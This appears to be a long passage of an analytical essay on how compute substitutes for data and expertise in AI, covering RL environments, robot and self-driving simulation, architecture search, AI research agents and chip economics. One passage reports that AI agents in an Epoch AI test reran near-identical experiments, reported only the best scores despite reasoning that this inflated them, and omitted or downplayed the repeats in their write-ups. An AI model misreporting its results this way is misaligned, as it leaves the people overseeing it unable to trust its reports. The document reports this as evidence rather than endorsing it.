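Environments are slow to build. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming contest sites that did not publish their tests, so it had a model write candidate tests. It removed any that correct solutions failed and kept those that incorrect solutions failed. The bug-fixing tasks in its main collection came from real reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Training on a wrong answer teaches a model to avoid the right one, and even experts make mistakes when writing problems. Epoch AI's June corrections addressed errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath's problems.

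Writing these tasks can cost more than the compute used to train on them. Suppose an expert charges $150 an hour and takes ten hours to write and check one hard problem. Ten thousand such problems would cost $15 million, while 100,000 GPU-hours of training at $5 each would cost $500,000. DeepSeek avoided most of this expense by using existing questions, but a developer training a model for accounting or engineering will find fewer of them.

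Environments are in some ways better to own than text. A model can attempt the same task thousands of times, and a supplier can sell one environment to several developers. But a task loses its value once models solve it every time, so developers need a steady supply of harder ones. OpenAI says it gave GPT-6 Astra "targeted training for professional environments". Companies that know how to do such work and judge its quality can therefore sell that expertise. This counts against Hwang's forecast that data owners would lose their advantage.

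Self-play could reduce the cost, as Absolute Zero does for programming puzzles. This works because Python can produce the correct answer to any valid puzzle using almost no compute. In accounting, a model could invent a company's records, but someone would still have to supply the rules for judging the accounts.

### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton expect experience to replace human data as the main source of progress. They argue that an agent eventually learns all it can from any fixed collection of data. An agent that learns by acting keeps producing new data, because as it improves it reaches situations it would not have reached before. They propose basing rewards on measurements of the world. For example, a fitness assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from its pupil's exam results.

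Investors have taken the idea seriously. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was about $1 billion, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026).

Mathematics and programming support Silver and Sutton's case, since models there have improved enormously by learning from their own attempts. But R1-Zero and the Absolute Zero models had first been trained on human text, whereas AlphaZero started from random moves. Silver and Sutton's wider claim also depends on how soon the result of an action can be measured. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps in sequence. If a fitness assistant had to wait three months to see the effect of each change in its advice, the same number of steps would take 2,600 years. More users would make each measurement more accurate but would not shorten the wait. A simulation of how people respond to exercise would be much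 faster, though someone would first have to build it from records of real people.

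## 2020–2026: Simulation and real-world data in robots and self-driving cars

Hwang expected simulation to replace real-world data in robotics, among other fields. When a robot falls over or drops something, the result is clear within seconds, so its training does not involve the long wait that would slow the training of a fitness assistant.

### Walking and flying

When OpenAI trained its robot hand, CPUs ran the simulator and GPUs trained the network. Moving data between the two kinds of chip can take up to 50 times as long as the GPU's own calculations. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues ran the simulator on the GPU as well. A single workstation card, Nvidia's RTX A6000, simulated 4,096 copies of the four-legged robot ANYmal.

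In each round of training, each of the 4,096 robots took 24 actions, one every fiftieth of a second, and the algorithm then updated the network they all shared. Over 1,500 rounds, this came to 4,096 × 24 × 1,500 = 147 million actions, or 34 days of walking. Training took less than 20 minutes, compared with 12 to 120 hours for earlier work on difficult ground. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost less than a dollar.

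The robots began on easy ground. A robot that walked off the edge of its 8-metre square started next on a harder one, and a robot that covered less than half the expected distance moved to an easier one. Stairs grew from 5 to 20 centimetres high as the difficulty increased. In simulation, the trained network climbed 20-centimetre stairs almost every time. The real ANYmal also managed stairs and obstacles, but it had to map the ground with laser scans, and errors in the map made it less steady. The researchers limited its speed to 0.6 metres per second.

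Two years later, a drone called Swift raced against human champions (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues first trained it for 50 minutes on a workstation with one RTX 3090, a GPU sold for video games. In that time, 100 simulated drones took 100 million actions, equivalent to about 12 days of flying.

The researchers then used real flights to correct the simulator:

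1. They flew the drone on the track in three full runs, which took about 50 seconds in total, while outside cameras measured its exact position.
2. They compared these measurements with the simulator's predictions and with the position that the drone had calculated from its own sensors.
3. They added models of both errors to the simulator and trained the network for another 20 million actions.

Kaufmann and colleagues measured how one drone behaved on one track instead of randomising the physics. They had also used recorded flights to model the air's effect on the drone, so they needed more real data than the 50 seconds.

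Swift won 15 of 25 races and beat each of its three opponents more often than it lost. Its best time was half a second faster than any human's. Eight of its ten losses involved a collision with the other drone or a gate. The human pilots could sometimes recover from a crash and cope with changes in lighting, neither of which Swift had trained for.

Both projects support Hwang's claim that simulation can replace real data (1), but neither suggests that this favours the firms with the most chips. Each used one GPU for about an hour or less. More hardware would not have helped Rudin and colleagues much, because their algorithm learned poorly when each robot contributed less than about half a second of continuous movement per round. Knowing how to build the simulator and the training program mattered more than owning a large cluster.

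### Why handling objects is harder

Even for walking, the simulator spent much of its time calculating where things touched. Rudin and colleagues shortened this step by checking for contact only at the robot's feet, lower legs, knees and body. Their network received joint measurements and the height of the ground at 108 points, so it also did not have to interpret images.

A robot hand touches an object in many places at once, and a small error in the simulated friction can determine whether the object slips. Cloth and plastic bags also change shape as the hand moves them. The robot usually has to work from camera images, and it will encounter objects that were not in the simulator. A customer of the robotics company Physical Intelligence cites packing online orders, where conventional automation had failed because of differences in the items, the soft packaging and the surrounding machinery.

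In 2026, researchers made progress on this variety by simulating many more objects. *MolmoB0T* describes robots trained on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations in more than 200,000 virtual scenes. A scripted program produced the demonstrations. It had the exact position of every object, so it could plan a grasp and try again if the grasp failed. A neural network then learned to choose the same movements from camera images.

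The researchers compared their models with π0.5, a robot model from Physical Intelligence, in 120 real trials of picking up and placing objects:

| Model | Real robot data | Success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Over 10,000 hours | 39.2% |
| MolmoBot-Pi0, which copies the older π0 design | None | 46.5% |
| MolmoBot | None | 79.2% |

The test suited the simulated data, because four of its six kinds of task involved picking things up. But the older π0 did much worse than the copy with the same design, so the simulated demonstrations helped. The project was less successful with doors. A robot trained to pull them open grasped the handle in four of nine attempts and opened the door in two, though hardware faults contributed to the failures.

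*SimScale* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) started with one human demonstration per task, performed in simulation. For the task of hanging a mug on a stand, AI agents searched the web for pictures of mugs and wrote a program to generate mugs of many shapes. One agent checked that the program covered the common shapes, and another checked that the mugs were physically possible and had handles that would hang. Other agents adapted the demonstration to each mug, and existing software varied the starting positions.

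With 10 objects and 1,000 demonstrations per task, the real robots succeeded 57.6 percent of the time on average. With 160 objects and 16,000 demonstrations, they succeeded more than 96 percent of the time on each of three two-armed tasks. Dai and colleagues' method also did 30 percent better than training on 60 real demonstrations per task, though 60 is a small number and the three tasks used rigid objects (pots, mugs and chargers). Other approaches have transferred less well. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026), about 800 synthetic demonstrations per task gave a real arm an average success rate of 35 percent.

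The best of these projects have largely replaced robot demonstrations with compute, but they still depend on other real-world data. MolmoBot began as a model trained on pictures and text, and SimScale's agents needed photographs of real mugs.

### Recording people at work

Other companies have instead collected real demonstrations on a large scale. Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that robotics has no public stock of data comparable to the text on the web. The traditional way to create such data is teleoperation, in which a person uses controls to move a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and joint movements. A neural network then learns to predict the next movement, much as a language model predicts the next token.

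Teleoperation requires a robot and a person for every hour of data. The operator often cannot feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work difficult. Potter understands that only part of the data companies collect is useful. *Why Cost Transparency Matters*, a robotics supplier's guide, estimates that an operator costs $36–40 an hour in a mid-priced American city. At $40 an hour, half a million hours would cost $20 million in labour alone, somewhat more than the chips for Beam's pretraining.

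Recording people doing the work themselves is cheaper than having them teleoperate robots. *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI*, a personal essay, lists collections of video filmed from the worker's viewpoint, ranging from 829 hours in Apple's EgoDex to 100,000 hours in Egocentric-100K, which 14,228 industrial workers recorded. But video does not show how hard a hand presses, and a robot's hand may not be able to copy a human one.

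The start-up Generalist gives people wearable devices that record their movements. In November 2025, its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and other workplaces, growing by over 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026 the total had passed half a million hours, or 57 years.

The company measured what this data was worth by training its robots with and without it:

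| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The first two columns use the same design, so the 45-point difference comes from pretraining. The rise from GEN-0 to GEN-1 also reflects more compute, new algorithms and reinforcement learning. Generalist needed about an hour of robot data per task for GEN-1, in addition to the recordings of people. The company acknowledges that GEN-1 does not reach 99 percent on every task it has tried.

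GEN-0's error on new tasks fell as a power law with the amount of pretraining data, as language models' error does. A model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more training, while one with 7 billion kept improving. Data and compute therefore complemented each other here too. The variety and quality of the data mattered more than the number of hours.

Like GPT-3, the latest version needs very little data for each new task. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) reports an average success rate of 59 percent on ten short tasks after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without any further training. Ten training steps on five minutes of data raised this to 83 percent. The model had never trained on simulated data, but its training with real objects made a few seconds of demonstration in a simulator enough for some tasks.

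Physical Intelligence has also found that skills carry over between tasks and machines. In its *π0.7* (2026), a robot folded laundry even though the company had recordings only of other robots folding it. The transfer saved some data collection but did not make it unnecessary.

### Real and simulated miles

Self-driving cars have to deal with weather, road layouts and other people's decisions. By February 2026, Google's sister company Waymo had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, and billions more in simulation (Waymo, 2026).

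Real miles show how other road users behave and how often things happen, but they contain few examples of rare events:

| The event happens once in | Expected examples in 200 million miles | Miles needed for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 2,000 | 100 million |
| 10 million miles | 20 | 10 billion |
| 1 billion miles | 0.2 | 1 trillion |

Waymo would have to drive 50 times as many miles as it has so far to collect 1,000 examples of an event that happens once in 10 million miles. A simulator can produce these examples without putting anyone in danger. It can also replay a real drive with a different decision, for example to find out whether the car could have safely kept going instead of yielding.

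Simulators that rebuild a scene from recordings work well only near the original route, because the cameras did not record what lay elsewhere. Waymo now uses a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what the sensors would record next, based on their earlier recordings and the car's actions. Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, which produces a continuous scene. Long scenes take more computation and are harder to keep realistic.

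The Waymo World Model is based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive 3D scenes. DeepMind trained Genie 3 on a very large and varied set of videos, so it can depict things Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo then trained it further to produce readings from lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances. Waymo's engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other vehicles, or convert an ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

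### A learned simulator needs real data

An engineer can write a simulator for a walking robot mostly from the laws of physics, but nobody knows the equations for how a cyclist reacts to a hesitating car. A world model has to learn such behavior from recordings. Training Genie 3 required videos, and extending it to lidar required lidar readings, which ordinary videos do not contain.

Waymo's simulated elephant may look right because Genie 3 learned from videos of elephants, but Waymo has few or no real encounters it could use to check how an elephant would react to its car. The company's announcement gives no figures for how accurately simulated road users behave or how much the simulations improve its driving. The world model makes rare scenes easier to produce, but it is less clear whether a car trained on them learns to respond correctly.

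Nvidia uses the same approach for robots. Nvidia's *R²D²* describes DreamGen, which uses a world model to turn a small number of real demonstrations into many synthetic ones. Nvidia says this let it develop GR00T N1.5, a model for humanoid robots, in 36 hours rather than the months needed to collect demonstrations. That figure presumably leaves out the time and data it took to build the world model.

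A world model can still greatly reduce the data a developer has to collect, because the developer can collect common scenes once and then generate many rare ones. This helps companies that already have large collections of video or sensor readings. Waymo had its own driving records and access to Google DeepMind's model, while a newcomer with only chips would have had neither.

### Which tasks still depend on data collection?

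By late 2026, compute could supply nearly all the practice that robots needed to walk over rough ground and that drones needed to race around a known track. Simulation was also becoming a good substitute for demonstrations of how to move rigid objects. Real recordings remained important for handling soft materials, for work that varies from one building to the next, and for driving among people. Nobody has yet compared simulation on the scale of MolmoBot with Generalist's half a million hours of recordings on the same tasks, so the division between simulated and real data could change again.

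Hwang was therefore right about an important part of robotics, but his claim that data owners would lose much of their advantage (3) looks doubtful for the rest. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in which customers upload their own data, adapt the company's model on chips the company manages, and pay to run the result. This fits his prediction that other industries would rent AI (5). But while a warehouse that has recorded its own packing work can rent the model and chips, its competitors cannot get those recordings unless it shares them.

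## 2016–2026: Using compute in place of expert designers

Compute can also stand in for some of the experts who design machine learning systems. At first, meta-learning automated narrow parts of their work, such as choosing the layers of a network. By 2026, AI agents could read papers, write code and run experiments for days. Hwang expected automated design to mainly help firms that already had experts and chips.

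### Learning how to learn

Training normally updates a model's parameters by a rule that a person has written. The simplest rule multiplies the slope of the error by a fixed step size and subtracts the result from the parameter. If a parameter is 3, the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.1, the new value is 2.8.

In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) replaced this rule with a small neural network, called a learned optimiser. It takes in the slope, keeps a memory of earlier slopes, and outputs the change to the parameter. They used it to train another network for 100 steps, added up the errors at each step, and adjusted the optimiser to reduce the total.

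The learned optimiser trained small image networks faster than the standard rules did. It still worked on networks that were twice as wide or had an extra layer, but failed on those that applied a different activation function after each layer. An expert would still have had to check whether it suited a new problem.

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, keeps the ordinary training rule but learns good starting values for the parameters. Suppose the ideal value of a parameter is 2 for one task and 6 for another, and a single training step moves it halfway to the ideal. Starting at 2 is perfect for the first task but leaves the second off by 2 after one step. Starting at 4 leaves both off by 1. MAML searches for starting values like 4, from which a few examples are enough to learn any task in a family of related tasks.

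MAML classified pictures from five unfamiliar categories with 49 percent accuracy after seeing one example of each and 63 percent after seeing five of each, compared with 20 percent for guessing. It needed many similar tasks to train on. GPT-3 later learned from its prompt without anyone assembling such a collection of tasks.

### Searching for network designs

Architecture search automates the choice of layers and connections. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used this loop:

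1. A controller, which is itself a small network, writes a description of a new network, choosing such things as the number and size of the filters in each layer.
2. A GPU trains the new network and tests it on pictures held back from training.
3. The score serves as a reward, and reinforcement learning makes the choices behind high scores more likely.

The controller tried 12,800 networks. Zoph and colleagues later reported that the search used 800 GPUs for 28 days. The best network misclassified 3.65 percent of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, which was about as good as the best human designs.

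Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, replaced the controller with evolution. Their program kept a population of 100 trained networks. It repeatedly drew 25 at random, copied the best of them with one small change, trained the copy, and discarded the oldest network in the population rather than the worst. A design therefore could not survive on one lucky score, because its copies had to score well too. On the same hardware, evolution found good designs sooner than a controller did. An enlarged version of one of the evolved designs set a record of 83.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet.

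Both methods used nearly all their compute to train networks that they threw away. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) treated every candidate design as part of one large network. Candidates with a layer in common use the same parameters for it, so the program can test a new design without training it from scratch.

| Search | Hardware | GPU-hours | CIFAR-10 error |
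|---|---|---|---|
| Controller (2016) | 800 GPUs for 28 days | 538,000 | 3.65% |
| Evolution (2018) | 450 GPUs for 7 days | 75,600 | 3.34% |
| Controller with shared parameters (2018) | 1 GPU for under 16 hours | under 16 | 2.89% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the last search used a faster GPU and its final network was trained on pictures with random patches hidden, which lowers the error. Even so, sharing made a search affordable for a student.

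In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested how much sophisticated search methods contributed by picking designs at random, again with shared parameters. Their best network had an error of 2.85 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.76 percent for DARTS, a leading search method. On a language test, random search did slightly better than DARTS.

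Random search can only do this well if most of the available designs are already good. Experts had chosen which layers and connections the programs could combine, so the search was filling in details of a human design. People also designed the Transformer, the most influential architecture of the period. By OpenAI's estimates, training it took less than a hundredth of the compute that the first architecture search used.

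### AlphaEvolve

A language model can propose changes to any program, so a search no longer needs a fixed set of parts. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, combines a language model with the kind of evolutionary search that Real and colleagues used. The model reads some of the best programs found so far and suggests edits. Another program runs and scores the edited versions, and the best ones are added to the collection that the model draws from. People supply the starting program and the scoring program.

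Google measured several gains in its own operations:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Measured gain |
|---|---|
| A matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average |
| GPU code for the attention step of a Transformer | Up to 32.5% faster |
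| An arithmetic circuit for a coming TPU | Removed unnecessary bits |

Judging by the first row, the routine took up only about 5 percent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Gains like these are worth more to a company with more hardware. Recovering 0.7 percent of capacity frees 7,000 chips for a company that has a million, but only seven for one that has a thousand.

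Agents have since done well on other research tasks that a program can score. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* had 18 models try to improve the optimiser for a small language model, a modern version of the task Andrychowicz and colleagues attempted. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, closing 82 percent of the gap to the human record over 8.7 days. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36 percent.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas did not help. Public benchmarks already existed for these behaviours, so the agents could score one method after another.

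### Agents with an open question

Much research has no such score to start from. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate credit for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

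They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The agents failed mainly in judgement. Their first ideas resembled those of the human authors, but the agents dropped these ideas after small tests on data they had made up or picked by hand. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers raised many of the objections human experts later made, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach.

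Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the work. But nearly all the same problems appeared when one experiment was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that combines an open search for ideas with a numerical score. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a way to improve a trained model. Epoch AI compared their methods with SDPO, a recent technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

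Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement, or 15 percent after allowing for how much its method slowed training, and it appeared to have copied earlier techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both had repeated almost identical runs and reported the best scores. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The models' reasoning included the fact that this would inflate their results. Sol's write-up omitted the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

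Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did not match it either. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 gave up on implementing it after several failed experiments. Implementing a known idea was therefore also difficult. Because the write-ups were misleading, a laboratory still needs experts to check what its agents report.

### How much AI speeds up the leading laboratories

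Anthropic has published the most figures about its own work. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software as of May 2026. According to a securities filing in October, the share passed 90 percent in September, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures measure the amount of code, which can grow much faster than the research that depends on it.

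Anthropic's second figure concerns research as a whole. In September it estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the estimate in English). A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the method:

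1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents for July 2026.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 types of work.
3. Claude investigated how staff did each type and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate copy of Claude rated each type on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no people).

At level 4, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. No work reached level 5. The method's weakness is that Claude both gathered and graded the evidence. The share of tasks is also a poor measure of speed, since the remaining work may delay everything.

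According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that stay slow limit the gain from speeding up the rest. If writing code took half of a project's time and became 45 times faster, the project would finish a little under twice as fast.

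METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks trying to measure the overall effect. It studied internal test results, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

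The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

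A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot on a single task with a clear score. Because it compared two models, it does not show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

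Some evidence also comes from outside Anthropic. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an analysis of 41 main contributors to OpenAI's public Codex software. Language models estimated how long each change would have taken an engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, a contributor's changes for the day added up to more than 24 estimated hours on 8 percent of working days, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

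### Do more digital researchers help without more chips?

If AI could do all of this research, a company could have millions of digital researchers. They might improve AI software faster and faster without new hardware, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls a software intelligence explosion. Epoch AI objected that researchers need chips to run the experiments that show them what works.

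The disagreement is about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. It is zero for perfect complements and infinite for perfect substitutes. Forethought uses a standard economic formula:

**Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

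Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, all equal to 1 today. The weight α is 0.5. The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ), so it is below 1 when ρ is negative.

Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research, but pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.4. If the number of researchers grows tenfold and compute stays the same, the labour term becomes 10^−0.4, or 0.40. The average of this and the compute term, which stays at 1, is 0.70, and 0.70^(−2.5) is 2.4, so research would progress only 2.4 times as fast.

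| Research labour, with compute fixed | ρ = 0 (elasticity 1) | ρ = −0.2 (0.83) | ρ = −0.4 (0.71) | ρ = −1 (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 | 1.998 |
| No limit | No limit | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

Forethought thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, for several reasons:

- The manufacturing estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, so they are a poor guide to a thousandfold change.
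- They measure the effect of more workers, whereas AI researchers could also become smarter and faster.
- Companies find new ways to work when one input becomes plentiful, so long-run estimates tend to be higher than short-run ones.
- Better software makes each experiment cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.

A sceptic could object that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that better software does not make more of them possible. Forethought replies that progress did not slow over the past decade, even though such experiments became rarer because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips. But total compute was growing quickly throughout, so that decade's progress shows little about what would happen if compute stopped growing.

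Forethought also finds the ceilings implausibly low. It doubts that unlimited numbers of superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, because they could shrink many experiments, stop them early or design them better. This is an informed intuition. Forethought still puts the chance of an explosion at only 10 to 40 percent. It defines an explosion as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware.

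People in the industry disagree just as widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses Anthropic's view that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly 40 times faster labour, about ten times the productivity gain it had seen. Redwood guesses that 5 times faster labour would be enough. In the formula, Redwood's guess fits a ρ of about −0.4, while Anthropic's view fits about −1, where progress could never go much beyond twice its present speed.

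METR later found that the pace had doubled, but this does not settle the matter because Anthropic's compute was not fixed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but a company that keeps adding chips may not reach the limit that Epoch AI described.

### Who gains from automated research?

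Automated research helps small laboratories in some ways. For a few thousand dollars, anyone can rent an agent that does the engineering for a research project. Each method in Chen and colleagues' study needed only about half an hour of training on one GPU, so a university could run hundreds of such trials.

Larger experiments soon become too expensive. OpenRSI, which tests agents on realistic model development, lists sample tasks that need about 18,000 and 21,000 H100-hours per run, which would cost around $40,000 at $2 an hour. By contrast, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion. Leading companies can also use their newest models before releasing them, and METR's pilot suggests that a better model can save researchers a lot of time.

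Cheap research labour may also make chips more valuable. For a company with 1,000 times today's research labour and a ρ of −0.4, doubling labour again would raise its pace from 4.9 to 5.0, while doubling its compute for experiments would raise it to 9.3. If ρ were 0, doubling either would help equally, but a company with more chips could still run more digital researchers on them.

Hwang's expectation therefore looks right about chips but less clearly right about experts. A small team now needs fewer engineers than it did in 2018, but it still needs people who can choose a promising question and tell when an agent's result is only noise.

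## 2018–2026: What specialised chips did to the price and flexibility of computing

Most of these advances, from robot simulators to agents that run their own experiments, depended on cheaper computing. Nvidia's 2016 flagship AI chip, the P100, cost $5,700 at release. Its 2022 flagship, the H100, cost $34,000 but did 17 times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI. At about six times the price, the H100 was therefore about 100 times as fast.

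At 16 bits per number, the H100 was only 47 times as fast as the P100 (989 trillion FLOP/s against 21 trillion), or about 8 times as fast per dollar. The other factor of two probably comes from 8-bit numbers, which the H100 multiplies twice as fast and for which the P100 had no special circuits.

### What a dollar buys now

Epoch AI estimates that average performance per dollar spent on AI chips continued to rise from 2023 to 2025, by 49 percent a year after inflation. It rose about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as companies switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300.

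This estimate multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same.

| Chip, late 2025 | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Price used |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | What customers pay |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | What customers pay |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | What customers pay |
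| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | What Amazon pays its suppliers |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | What Google pays its suppliers |

The last two figures favour Google and Amazon because Nvidia's prices include its profit. If gross margin makes up three-quarters of the GB300's price, about what Nvidia reports for the whole company, the chip would score 9.3 at cost. The TPU's advantage may therefore come mostly from avoiding Nvidia's margin, which a company can do only if it buys enough chips to justify designing its own.

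The GB300's score also depends on its unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, it is only 2.5 times as fast as an H100, and Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $42,000, compared with $26,000 for an H100 in 2025. A developer who needs 8-bit numbers would therefore get about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar as with an H100.

Chips explain only part of the fall in the price of AI. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, a 49 percent annual improvement in chips accounts for between a sixth and a quarter of that decline. Better algorithms and competition between sellers also lowered the price.

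### Where the speed came from

Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, has broken down a thousandfold gain in single-chip speed between 2012 and 2023 into separate factors. The first three factors below come from Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), and the last comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing*.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 8 | 16 |
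| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once, such as the tensor core's | 12.5 |
| Smaller transistors, from 28 to 5 nanometres | 2.5 |
| Skipping parameters that are zero | 2 |
| All four multiplied together | 1,000 |

The last factor applies only to networks in which half of the parameters are zero in a fixed pattern, and few large language models have that pattern. The split probably also understates manufacturing's contribution. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, while Nvidia's 2012 chip had 7 billion, and designers needed the extra ones to build so many arithmetic units. Epoch AI lists transistor density among the most important recent advances, along with chip design and shorter numbers.

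A chip can fetch twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones in the same time. Shorter numbers also need a smaller circuit to multiply them. Its size shrinks roughly with the square of the number's length, just as long multiplication takes a quarter of the steps when the numbers have half as many digits. This may be why Nvidia credits a fourfold cut in length with a sixteenfold gain. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for a whole chip gives a smaller gain, with each halving of the length roughly doubling the speed.

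A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Nvidia's NVFP4 format makes this workable by giving each group of 16 numbers a shared scale. The available sizes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each positive or negative. Suppose the largest number in a group is −0.040. The chip can set the scale to 0.040 ÷ 6, or 0.00667, and round the numbers as follows:

| Original parameter | Divided by the scale | Stored in 4 bits | Value the chip uses |
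|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013 | 1.95 | 2 | 0.0133 |
| −0.040 | −6 | −6 | −0.0400 |
| 0.006 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.0067 |
| 0.024 | 3.6 | 4 | 0.0267 |

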